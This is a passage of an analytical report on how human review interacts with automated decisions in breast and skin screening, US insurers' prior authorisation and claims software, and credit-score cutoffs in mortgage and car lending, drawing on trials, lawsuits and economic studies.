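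Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading. Reading every mammogram twice would take 200 readings for 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 women would have had one reading and 12 would have had two. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but most women no longer got a second opinion.

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which no human read the mammograms that AI software classed as low risk. These were treated as normal, and two radiologists, with AI support, read the others. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes the results for 31,301 women who attended screening between 2022 and 2024.

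| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |

The strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or roughly seven extra recalls per extra cancer. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. Among women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls were stable while the workload fell by 65.5%.

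No woman in the trial depended on the software alone. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that each examination went through both standard double reading and the AI strategy. This was a sensible safeguard, and it let the researchers compare the two strategies on the same women. The trial therefore measured what the AI strategy would have decided, without exposing women to the consequences.

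No cancer is detected in the cleared mammograms under this strategy, so the extra cancers all came from the remaining third, where radiologists with AI support found enough to outweigh any cancers in the cleared group. Detection could therefore have risen even if the software cleared some women whose cancer a radiologist would have noticed. Counting interval cancers among the cleared women would test safety more directly. The MASAI randomised trial reports interval cancers, but for a system that always kept a human reader.

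A no-reader strategy misses more cancers when the cutoff is higher. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an earlier simulation, used 2,652 examinations, 653 of which showed cancer. It reports that clearing scores up to 2 out of 10 would cut radiologists' workload by 17% and exclude 1% of the cancers. Clearing scores up to 5 would cut the workload by 47% and exclude 7% of the cancers. If these percentages held among 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, the higher cutoff would spare radiologists another 30,000 women's mammograms and exclude 36 more cancers, about one for every 830 women. Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway, so the real loss would be smaller.

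The registry entry for the Spanish trial, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, gives a cutoff of 7, higher than either of those. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different sets of images and AITIC's readers had AI support.

A screening programme that relies on software still needs people to read the images the software doesn't. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study of several ways to use AI, the system excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received. A coding error had already kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching it. Radiologists were still reading every examination, including those women's. The same error would have caused a sudden backlog in a programme that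 had cut its reading staff by two thirds.

### Where British law requires a human reader

Chest X-rays also suit automatic clearance, because many of them are normal. Oxipit sells software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist when its confidence is high. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) calls the software the only product with European certification for this purpose.

Certification does not settle whether a hospital may use the software that way. In the United Kingdom, the *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* allows software to support the evaluation of an image but says it "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* likewise requires a trained person to be responsible for every evaluation. Oxipit believes its reports could be acceptable if a radiologist signs them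 off and the hospital has robust quality checks. But a radiologist who signs 200 reports in a few minutes would probably have no more influence than the reviewer in Office A of the earlier loan example.

The regulations also divide screening by whether the image uses ionising radiation, regardless of how dangerous a mistake would be. Mammograms use X-rays, so under this guidance the United Kingdom would not allow the Spanish no-reader strategy, while the Swedish design keeps a radiologist for every woman. Photographs of the skin, and the retinal photographs that doctors use to screen people with diabetes for eye disease, involve no ionising radiation and fall outside these rules. An English hospital may therefore let software discharge a patient whose GP suspected melanoma, but may not let it report a healthy person's chest X-ray without a clinician.

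The rules may change, because a national commission has advised the British medicines and devices regulator to authorise new medical AI in stages, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. According to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, members of the public broadly supported AI in healthcare on conditions that included "meaningful human oversight". That condition is hard to reconcile with letting AI clear some patients without a clinician, unless oversight of the whole system counts.

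### How clinicians judge the remaining patients

These studies say much more about the software and the time it saves than about the decisions clinicians still make.

| | Cleared without a specialist | Evidence on missed disease | Workload | Decisions about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin pathway in the Vienna study | 31% and 25% | False negatives "rare" | 2,851 hours saved against face-to-face care | Teledermatologists discharged about a third |
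| AITIC's AI strategy | About 64%, on paper | 7.3 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 6.3 | 63.6% lower | Radiologists recalled about 15% |
| MASAI's AI group | None | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 | 44% lower | Sensitivity rose and specificity did not change |

The shares of discharged and recalled patients in the last column are estimates from the published percentages. The skin figure is based on the assumption that teledermatologists saw every patient the AI did not discharge.

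In AITIC, radiologists detected about 20 cancers per 1,000 women whose mammograms they read under the AI strategy, three times the rate under standard reading. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under each strategy. Radiologists may have judged the mammograms better because the software marked suspicious areas, or they may have become more willing to recall women because cancer was more common among those they saw. The trial changed both the marking and the cancer rate at once. To separate their effects, researchers could give all radiologists the same higher-risk mammograms with the same AI marks, but mix in the low-risk mammograms for only half of them.

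The skin study is similarly ambiguous. Clinicians booked routine follow-up for 12% of patients on the autonomous pathway, compared with 27% under standard teledermatology. Dermatologists may have become more decisive once the clearly benign lesions were gone. The AI may also have discharged some patients whom a doctor would have watched, since a doctor who is slightly unsure about a lesion can ask to see it again in a few months, while software limited to discharge or referral cannot.

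In a wider review of 27 studies of AI and digital triage in emergency and acute care, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found that researchers often reported how well a model ranked patients overall, but gave incomplete results for the thresholds at which clinicians would act. A model can rank patients well overall and still put a few seriously ill people at the bottom of the list, where automatic clearance would send them home.

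NICE's 2025 list of evidence to collect on DERM includes the accuracy of teledermatology with and without the software, and the number of patients who still need a face-to-face appointment. NHS England also wants trusts to record how they use dermatology staff before and after introducing it. These records could show whether dermatologists spend the saved hours on the remaining lesions, on patients with other skin conditions, or on neither. The records would not easily show whether dermatologists judge the remaining lesions better, because a combined accuracy figure mixes their mistakes with the software's. To measure that, hospitals would have to record each dermatologist's decision and how long it took, and compare the decision with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

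## What happens when insurers approve automatically and send only the rest to a clinician?

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Many insurers let software approve the requests that meet its criteria and send the rest to clinicians, who alone may refuse them. As in medical screening, the software closes the cases it classifies as clear. But a wrong automatic approval mainly costs the insurer money, so patients are at greater risk in the cases that reach a clinician.

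In an invented example, EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers, receives two requests for an MRI scan of the spine. The first patient's notes record six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement. EviCore's algorithm gives the request a 97% chance of approval and approves it without anyone there reading it. The second patient has had the same physiotherapy, but her doctor left it out of the notes, and her request scores 70%. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the algorithm cannot refuse a request, so it passes hers to in-house nurses and doctors, who consult the company's guidelines. They may approve it, but if they find too little evidence that she needs the scan, a doctor may refuse. She can then appeal, and may win once her own doctor supplies the missing note.

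### Choosing what to scrutinise

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter, a payer strategist at Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that such statements are technically true, but that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

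Both sides have money at stake. UnitedHealth and Cigna are defending lawsuits over automated refusals. Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who earn more when insurers approve more. It is also working with one insurer to automate radiology requests.

Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could adjust its cutoff to send more requests for review, which made refusals more likely. For example, it could review everything that scored below 75%, or everything below 95%. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75% and reviewers would refuse 40 of them. Another 300 score between 75% and 95%, and reviewers would refuse 45 of those. Moving the cutoff from 75% to 95% raises refusals from 40 to 85, although no reviewer has become stricter. The share of requests reviewed by a person also rises, from 10% to 40%. This change is bad for patients unless the 45 additional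 scans refused were unnecessary.

Sutter's argument shows that clinicians can keep the power to refuse requests while losing the choice of which ones to scrutinise. That choice passes to whoever sets the criteria and the cutoff. The argument does not show that software increases refusals overall, because an insurer that sent every request to a doctor might refuse more of them.

Sutter adds that the insurers' experts used to check random samples of approved requests and now examine the cases that software sends them. Reviewers who see only those cases may start to expect a problem in each one, much as clinicians in the deferral experiment may have read meaning into the fact that the AI gave no answer. Doctors who submit requests don't know what the software checks, so they can add more detail to every request without knowing whether it will help.

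### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describes how little judgement can go into a doctor's refusal of a claim. It concerns PxDx, a system Cigna used for claims submitted after treatment, not for prior authorisation. But many states required a doctor to review medical refusals of these claims too.

Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures that it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure did not match its diagnosis, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to a company doctor. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

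Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each case. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to explain further.

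If the software's approval is treated as the default, a doctor at EviCore changes the outcome by refusing a request. PxDx marked claims for refusal, so a doctor using it changed the outcome only by paying a marked claim. ProPublica doesn't report how often this happened, but 1.2 seconds is hardly long enough to find a reason to pay.

### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

The dispute over nH Predict, a tool owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, concerns Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered,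 a newsletter critical of insurers.

A prediction like this can influence a decision without determining it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. If managers applied that target to each patient, a stay predicted to last 20 days could be only about five hours longer or shorter than predicted. If they applied it to the average across patients, staff would have more room for individual judgement but would have to balance longer stays with shorter ones. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's health services arm, Optum, says that the tool only guides discussions about what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

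Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims proceed. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how its tool, nH Predict, works and whether the designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over pay, evaluation and disciplinary records for staff who recommend post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay. It need not disclose the source code or data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In May the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial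 Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for class certification, the step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members.

*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers a wider set of refusals, by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insure nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Between 2019 and 2022, all three refused post-acute care at far higher rates than other care, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). Axios (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year as the company introduced automated processes. In its March order, the Minnesota court cites the Senate inquiry as finding that the refusal rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

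The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, but the company brought in a new contractor as well as new software, and may have changed staff targets. The software may also have found problems that earlier reviewers missed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Reversals on appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, and an appeal may include evidence that the first reviewer never saw. The reversal rate is therefore not a reliable error rate, though critics often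 treat it as one. The reversals amount to about 9% of all refusals, and the great majority of refusals were never reconsidered.

Reversal rates also vary greatly by type of care. The US health department's inspector general examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. KFF, a health policy research group, reports the refusal rates below from that work.

| Care requested | Refused | Reversed when patients appealed |
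|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

The reversal rates for the first two come from the HHS Office of Inspector General. Insurers refused skilled nursing least often, but they reversed nearly all the refusals that patients appealed. The office's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients appealed 18% of these refusals, so insurers reversed about 17 of every 100. The first reviewers were wrong in about 17% of refusals if every unappealed refusal was right, and in about 99% if every unappealed refusal was wrong.

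NaviHealth refused 14% of the skilled nursing requests it handled, compared with 11% for organisations that processed their own, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. These figures suggest weak first reviews but don't show whether nH Predict influenced them. The lawsuit's widely repeated "90% error rate" is also the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, patients appealed only 0.2% of refusals.

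The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) avoided this selection by drawing a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals from one week of June 2019. Experts checked them against Medicare's rules, and the office estimated that 13% of such refusals were for requests that met the rules. That is far below 80%, but at the same rate, the number of refusals in 2024 would include more than 500,000 wrong ones.

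### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). This six-year trial covers 13 kinds of service, such as spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes, in six states, with one technology company handling each state. A doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and face a review before payment. AI helps assess the requests, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay, according to *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* in the Financial Express. Doctors with a good approval record may later earn an exemption, which would extend automatic approval from individual requests to everything they submit.

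The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, believes they have no incentive to refuse requests because it monitors refusals and can cut payments or remove a company, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the money by preventing about 11% more spending, as long as patients did not overturn the extra refusals on appeal, because companies earn nothing from reversed refusals.

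The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Cohere, which handles Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, and officials estimated that 62% of requests there succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. That estimate is consistent with Cohere's account, since clinicians would have handled the other 38%.

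Review can also harm patients whose requests are eventually approved. Standard approvals at the University of Washington's medical system took three days before WISeR and 15 to 20 days under it, according to figures from the system given by Senator Cantwell's office.

In the first study of outcomes, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because these states adopted prior authorisation and the software together. Some patients may have been refused, while others may have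 given up waiting or had doctors who never requested approval.

### What a clinician's signature protects

State laws make the same distinction between approval and refusal. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, but software may still approve it. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must review each refusal individually and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or specifies where an insurer should put its cutoff. California's ban on software "delaying" care might apply to routing, since a request sent to a reviewer takes longer than one the software approves at once.

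Automatic approval works well for the patients who receive it. They get treatment sooner, and a human review could only have delayed or refused it.

Requiring a doctor to read each file also protects patients by making refusals expensive. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often paid small claims without question. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor had needed to read each file, the refusals would probably have cost more than they saved. Signing refusals in batches removed this protection, although every letter still carried a doctor's name.

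According to its former doctors, PxDx made review a formality. The skilled nursing reversals suggest that first reviews there were often poor, but insurers upheld most appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals, so a second review wouldn't always overturn a clinician's refusal. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and reversal rates separately for the requests that software sends to clinicians and those it doesn't, along with turnaround times. Most insurers don't provide that detail, according to TechTarget, so outsiders can't tell how often a clinician approves a request that the software would not.

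## What does lending show about human review on either side of a credit score cutoff?

A lender typically approves applicants with high credit scores, refuses those with low ones, and sends the rest to an underwriter, the employee who judges whether someone is likely to repay.

Staff can also override the score, either by approving an applicant who missed the cutoff (a low-side override) or by refusing one who met it (a high-side override). Low-side overrides are easier to check because the lender can see whether the borrower repays. After a high-side override there is no loan, so the lender never learns whether the refusal was right.

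In 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to find out why staff override a model and to track the results. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, suggest that it needs revision. American bank supervisors' joint fair-lending examination procedures from 2009 also list a lack of clear guidance on credit-score overrides as a warning sign of discrimination.

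### The line at 620

The best natural experiment on scrutiny around a cutoff comes from American mortgages and involves the FICO score. The score uses borrowers' credit history, but not their income or savings, to rank them by their chance of missing a payment, or worse, within two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, trace the cutoffs to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, wrote for lenders in the 1990s. In a 2011 draft, they describe a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac set out three levels of review. Lenders were to give applicants with credit scores above 660 a basic review and those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one. Below 620, they were to examine every aspect of the credit history in particular detail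 and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. But 620 was not a minimum, and both companies went on buying loans to people who scored below it.

Both companies then built these cutoffs into underwriting software. The software either recommends approval, which is usually final, or refers the application to the lender for manual underwriting. It never recommends refusal, so it resembles health insurers' systems that approve automatically and leave refusals to clinicians. In manual underwriting, the lender gathers more information, such as the applicant's cash reserves, irregular income and reasons for a recent missed payment, and may interview the applicant. An applicant who scores 619 is much more likely to go through manual underwriting than an otherwise similar applicant who scores 620.

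*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that about two thirds of new American mortgages in 2023 still went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software, including many that neither company bought directly.

### Two explanations for the same jump

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, found that borrowers with a credit score of 620 defaulted more often than borrowers at 619, although one would expect them to default slightly less often. They studied securitised loans, which lenders sell and investors hold in bundles. They argued that the difference arose because investors preferred loans scoring at least 620, and a lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to investigate the borrower, since someone else would bear the loss.

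A December 2008 draft by Keys and colleagues covers more than a million subprime home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans that required little or no proof of income, there were about twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff were 10% to 25% more likely to default, or 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average rate of about 5%. Interest rates, loan sizes relative to house values, and neighbourhood incomes did not jump at the cutoff.

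By contrast, the default rate on loans with full paperwork did not change significantly at another cutoff, 600, even though the number of these loans doubled there. Keys and colleagues think this is because scrutiny matters most for "soft" information, such as how stable someone's future income looks, which a lender has to work to obtain and can't easily pass on to an investor. If an applicant has already documented her income and savings, the lender has less left to discover.

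Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jumped but reject ease of sale as the cause. They argue that lenders examined applicants with scores below 620 more closely because they were following the guidelines and the software, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. They tested this with data that included loans the lenders had kept. If ease of sale caused the jump in defaults, the share of loans sold should also have jumped. The table shows their estimates for 2003 to 2007. "Conforming" loans are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and "jumbo" loans are too large.

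| Loans and cutoff | Change in default rate at the cutoff | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 620 | +3.3 points, from 23.2% | −0.6 points |
| Conforming, 660 | +2.1 points, from 15.3% | −0.2 points |
| Jumbo, 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points, from 80.7% |
| Jumbo, 660 | +3.2 points | No significant change |

These default rates are far higher than those Keys and colleagues found, partly because Bubb and Kaufman followed borrowers for three years instead of about two and counted anyone who ever fell at least 61 days behind on payments.

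Lenders also still made many more loans just above 620 than just below in 2008 and 2009, although by 2008 private firms had almost stopped bundling mortgages for the investors who were supposed to have caused the cutoff. The same pattern appeared in government-insured mortgages, nearly all of which lenders sell whatever the score.

### What the extra scrutiny was worth

On either explanation, lenders examined applicants below 620 more closely, and as a result those applicants' loans defaulted less often than loans to applicants just above 620. Bubb and Kaufman's model shows how this difference in review produces a jump in defaults at the cutoff and why a lender might accept that jump.

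Let x be the share of applicants with a given score who would repay. An investigation costs c, as a fraction of the loan, and exposes a share s of the people who would default. R is the most a borrower will agree to repay for each dollar borrowed. Those who default repay nothing. An investigation is then worth its cost only if

x < 1 − c/s

and lending is worthwhile at all, even after an investigation, only if

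x ≥ (1 − s + c) / (R − s).

In a hypothetical example, a lender makes loans of $100 and can ask for $130 back. An investigation costs $5 and identifies half of the applicants who would default. The lender then refuses applicants whose probability of repayment is below the lower cutoff of about 0.69, investigates those between the two cutoffs, and approves those above the upper cutoff of 0.90 without investigating.

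Applicants just below the upper cutoff are almost identical to those just above it, and about 10 in every 100 on each side would default.

| | Just below, investigated | Just above, approved automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be defaulters refused | 5 | 0 |
| Loans made | 95 | 100 |
| Loans that default | 5 (5.3%) | 10 (10%) |

The people with the better scores do worse because nobody investigated them. The gap between 5.3% and 10% is the effect of the investigation, but it does not prove that the lender should investigate more people. Investigating the 100 applicants just below the cutoff cost $500 and prevented five losses of $100, so the lender only broke even. Investigating applicants with higher scores would cost more than it saved.

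The example also shows that review can help some applicants and hurt others. If the lender could not investigate anyone, it would refuse everybody below about 0.77, where the $130 from each borrower who repays just covers the money lent. Applicants between 0.69 and 0.77 can therefore get a loan only if the lender investigates them. Those between 0.77 and 0.90 would all be approved without review, so an investigation can only change the outcome to a refusal.

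The real figures allow a rough estimate of how well closer scrutiny separated borrowers who would default from those who would not. Bubb and Kaufman counted 1,530 jumbo loans to borrowers who scored exactly 619 and 3,238 to borrowers who scored exactly 620. Around 31% of jumbo loans near the cutoff defaulted. If the rate was 30% at 619 and 33.4% at 620, the 1,708 additional loans at 620 had a default rate of about 36%. If equal numbers of people applied at each score, and closer scrutiny at 620 would have left a group like the one at 619, it would have stopped about 620 loans that defaulted and nearly 1,100 that did not.

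On these assumptions, the scrutiny identified bad risks only a little better than chance, and most of the applicants it kept from borrowing would have kept up their payments. It may still have been worthwhile for the lender, since a lender can lose far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. However, the assumptions may be wrong. Some borrowers may have waited until their scores reached 620 before applying, which would exaggerate the difference in numbers.

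The jump also doesn't separate the effect of the underwriter's judgement from that of paperwork. Lenders demanded fuller paperwork below each cutoff, and some applicants may have given up or been unable to supply it. A form that discourages people with unstable incomes would affect the default rate in much the same way as an underwriter who spots those incomes. The estimate also applies only close to the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about whether an underwriter would find anything useful in the file of someone who scores 750.

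### What remains disputed

The two sides still disagree about whether easier loan sales also weakened screening. Keys and colleagues said that laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell for a time. The jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned after the states relaxed them. Keys and colleagues took this as evidence that lenders were not just following a fixed rule.

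Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so the laws could have changed defaults at the cutoff without affecting loan sales. Compared with neighbouring states, the share of loans sold rose by 0.5 percentage points in New Jersey and did not change detectably in Georgia.

*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both sold and retained loans and again concluded that securitisation had affected the screening of subprime loans with little paperwork. Keys, Seru and Vig argued that this effect came partly from how quickly lenders could sell loans, and that researchers should consider private investors separately from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bubb and Kaufman object that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the conforming loans in their data belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They found that conforming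 loans took almost the same time to sell on either side of 620. Jumbo loans above the cutoff sold about three weeks sooner, a difference they consider too small to explain the jump in defaults.

Bubb and Kaufman also object to studying only loans with little paperwork, because asking for less paperwork is itself weaker screening. If lenders waive documents more often above 620, the low-paperwork borrowers on the two sides may differ for that reason alone. This is a serious problem for the original study. Their evidence that lenders had their own reason to look harder at borrowers below 620 is strong, particularly because the cutoff survived the collapse of private securitisation. But it does not rule out that ease of sale made some subprime lenders even more careless.

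### When the software's rule changes

Manual review below a cutoff matters less if the software starts approving more applications. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied the years when lenders first adopted Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's mortgage systems. Fannie Mae's software at first applied the company's existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's applied new statistical rules. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of automation from the effect of changing the standard.

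The new rules put less weight on a borrower's debt payments relative to income. Manual guidelines typically limit these payments to 36% of income, with some discretion. A 1996 report described Freddie Mac's system accepting ratios as high as 72%, initially for borrowers with strengths such as good credit or large savings. Lenders that adopted the system increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 17%. House prices also rose faster in areas where those lenders had a larger share of the market.

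Automation saved only about two days between application and closing. The people who rewrote the rule caused a larger change, which reached every lender that used the software. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that lending and house prices became more closely correlated between areas whose lenders had adopted the same system. A mistake in shared software is easier to correct, but it affects all users at once, whereas underwriters at different banks make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

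### Giving lenders room to depart from the score

The mortgage studies compare more scrutiny with less, but they can't separate the effect of judgement from that of paperwork. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) varied discretion directly. The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its AI model predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower that limit based on their own expertise and private information. The 428 suppliers had close to 500,000 customers between them.

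Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. When they raised limits, they changed them by more on average than when they cut them, which suggests they used discretion to pursue promising customers as well as to avoid bad ones.

Later payments and credit scores improved more among customers of the suppliers that had discretion than among customers of the other suppliers. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For all other firms, including private firms that used social media, discretion made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues conclude that AI models can now use information that once only a lender with a close relationship to the borrower would have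 had.

Where suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more sales. A supplier might reasonably accept some late payments in exchange for new business, which the model was not trained to value. Its overrides would then look like mistakes if judged only by late payments. A lender that tracks overrides only by default rates, as the supervisors' guidance might encourage, would miss the benefit of new business.

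The experiment did not compare people with a machine working alone, because suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. It was also short, and trade credit differs from a mortgage or a personal loan. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Car loans assigned at random to a person or a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriting with full automation. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation slides, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to it or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

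| | Human underwriters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the loans | 26.4% | 2.7 points higher |
| Default rate | About 23.5% | 1.6 points lower |
| Interest rate | Not given | 0.44 points higher |

The human default rate in the table is calculated from the reported difference, which the researchers describe as a 6.8% improvement. Some of the extra profit from machine underwriting came from higher loan prices, so borrowers assigned to a human underwriter got cheaper loans on average.

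The underwriters in this experiment did worst on the difficult loans, which are the ones selective automation would leave to them. According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people's results declined as loans became riskier and more complex. In the slides, the machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 percentage points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for others.

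Incentives explain part of this. To control risk, the lender imposed extra conditions on high-risk borrowers if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Dealerships took bids from several lenders, and an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a more competitive rate if the loan stayed just under that line. Human underwriters approved unusually risky borrowers just below the line, where they didn't have to ask for an exception. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

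The experiment didn't test how underwriters would do if they saw only hard cases and had more time for each. It also measured profit at one lender whose staff apparently wanted to win business, so the results may reflect their incentives more than human judgement in general. Because it compared completed loans, it doesn't show how many people each method wrongly refused.

It also does not show how a machine performs when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* reports that car lenders vary widely in how much they automate, and uses the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether unreliable data explain why some keep human underwriters. A model trained on ordinary years might classify a worker on temporary leave as having lost her job permanently, while an underwriter could ask her whether she expected to return.

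### Putting people back

*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides, describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made all its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions with access to the AI's recommendation.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the officers added more profit, beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned, when decisions used more soft information, and less when the officers' interests conflicted with the company's. This fits both experiments. The suppliers with the slider reduced credit risk where the model had little information, and the car underwriters did badly where their interest in winning a deal conflicted with the lender's interest in being repaid.

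How a lender presents AI recommendations may also affect loan officers' decisions. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, officers decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to question the recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

The lending evidence suggests that human review is more useful for an applicant who scores 610 because she has hardly any credit record than for one who scores 610 after many missed payments, but a score cutoff treats both the same way.

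### When the score itself is the decision

European law also distinguishes between decisions made by a person and decisions made automatically from a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

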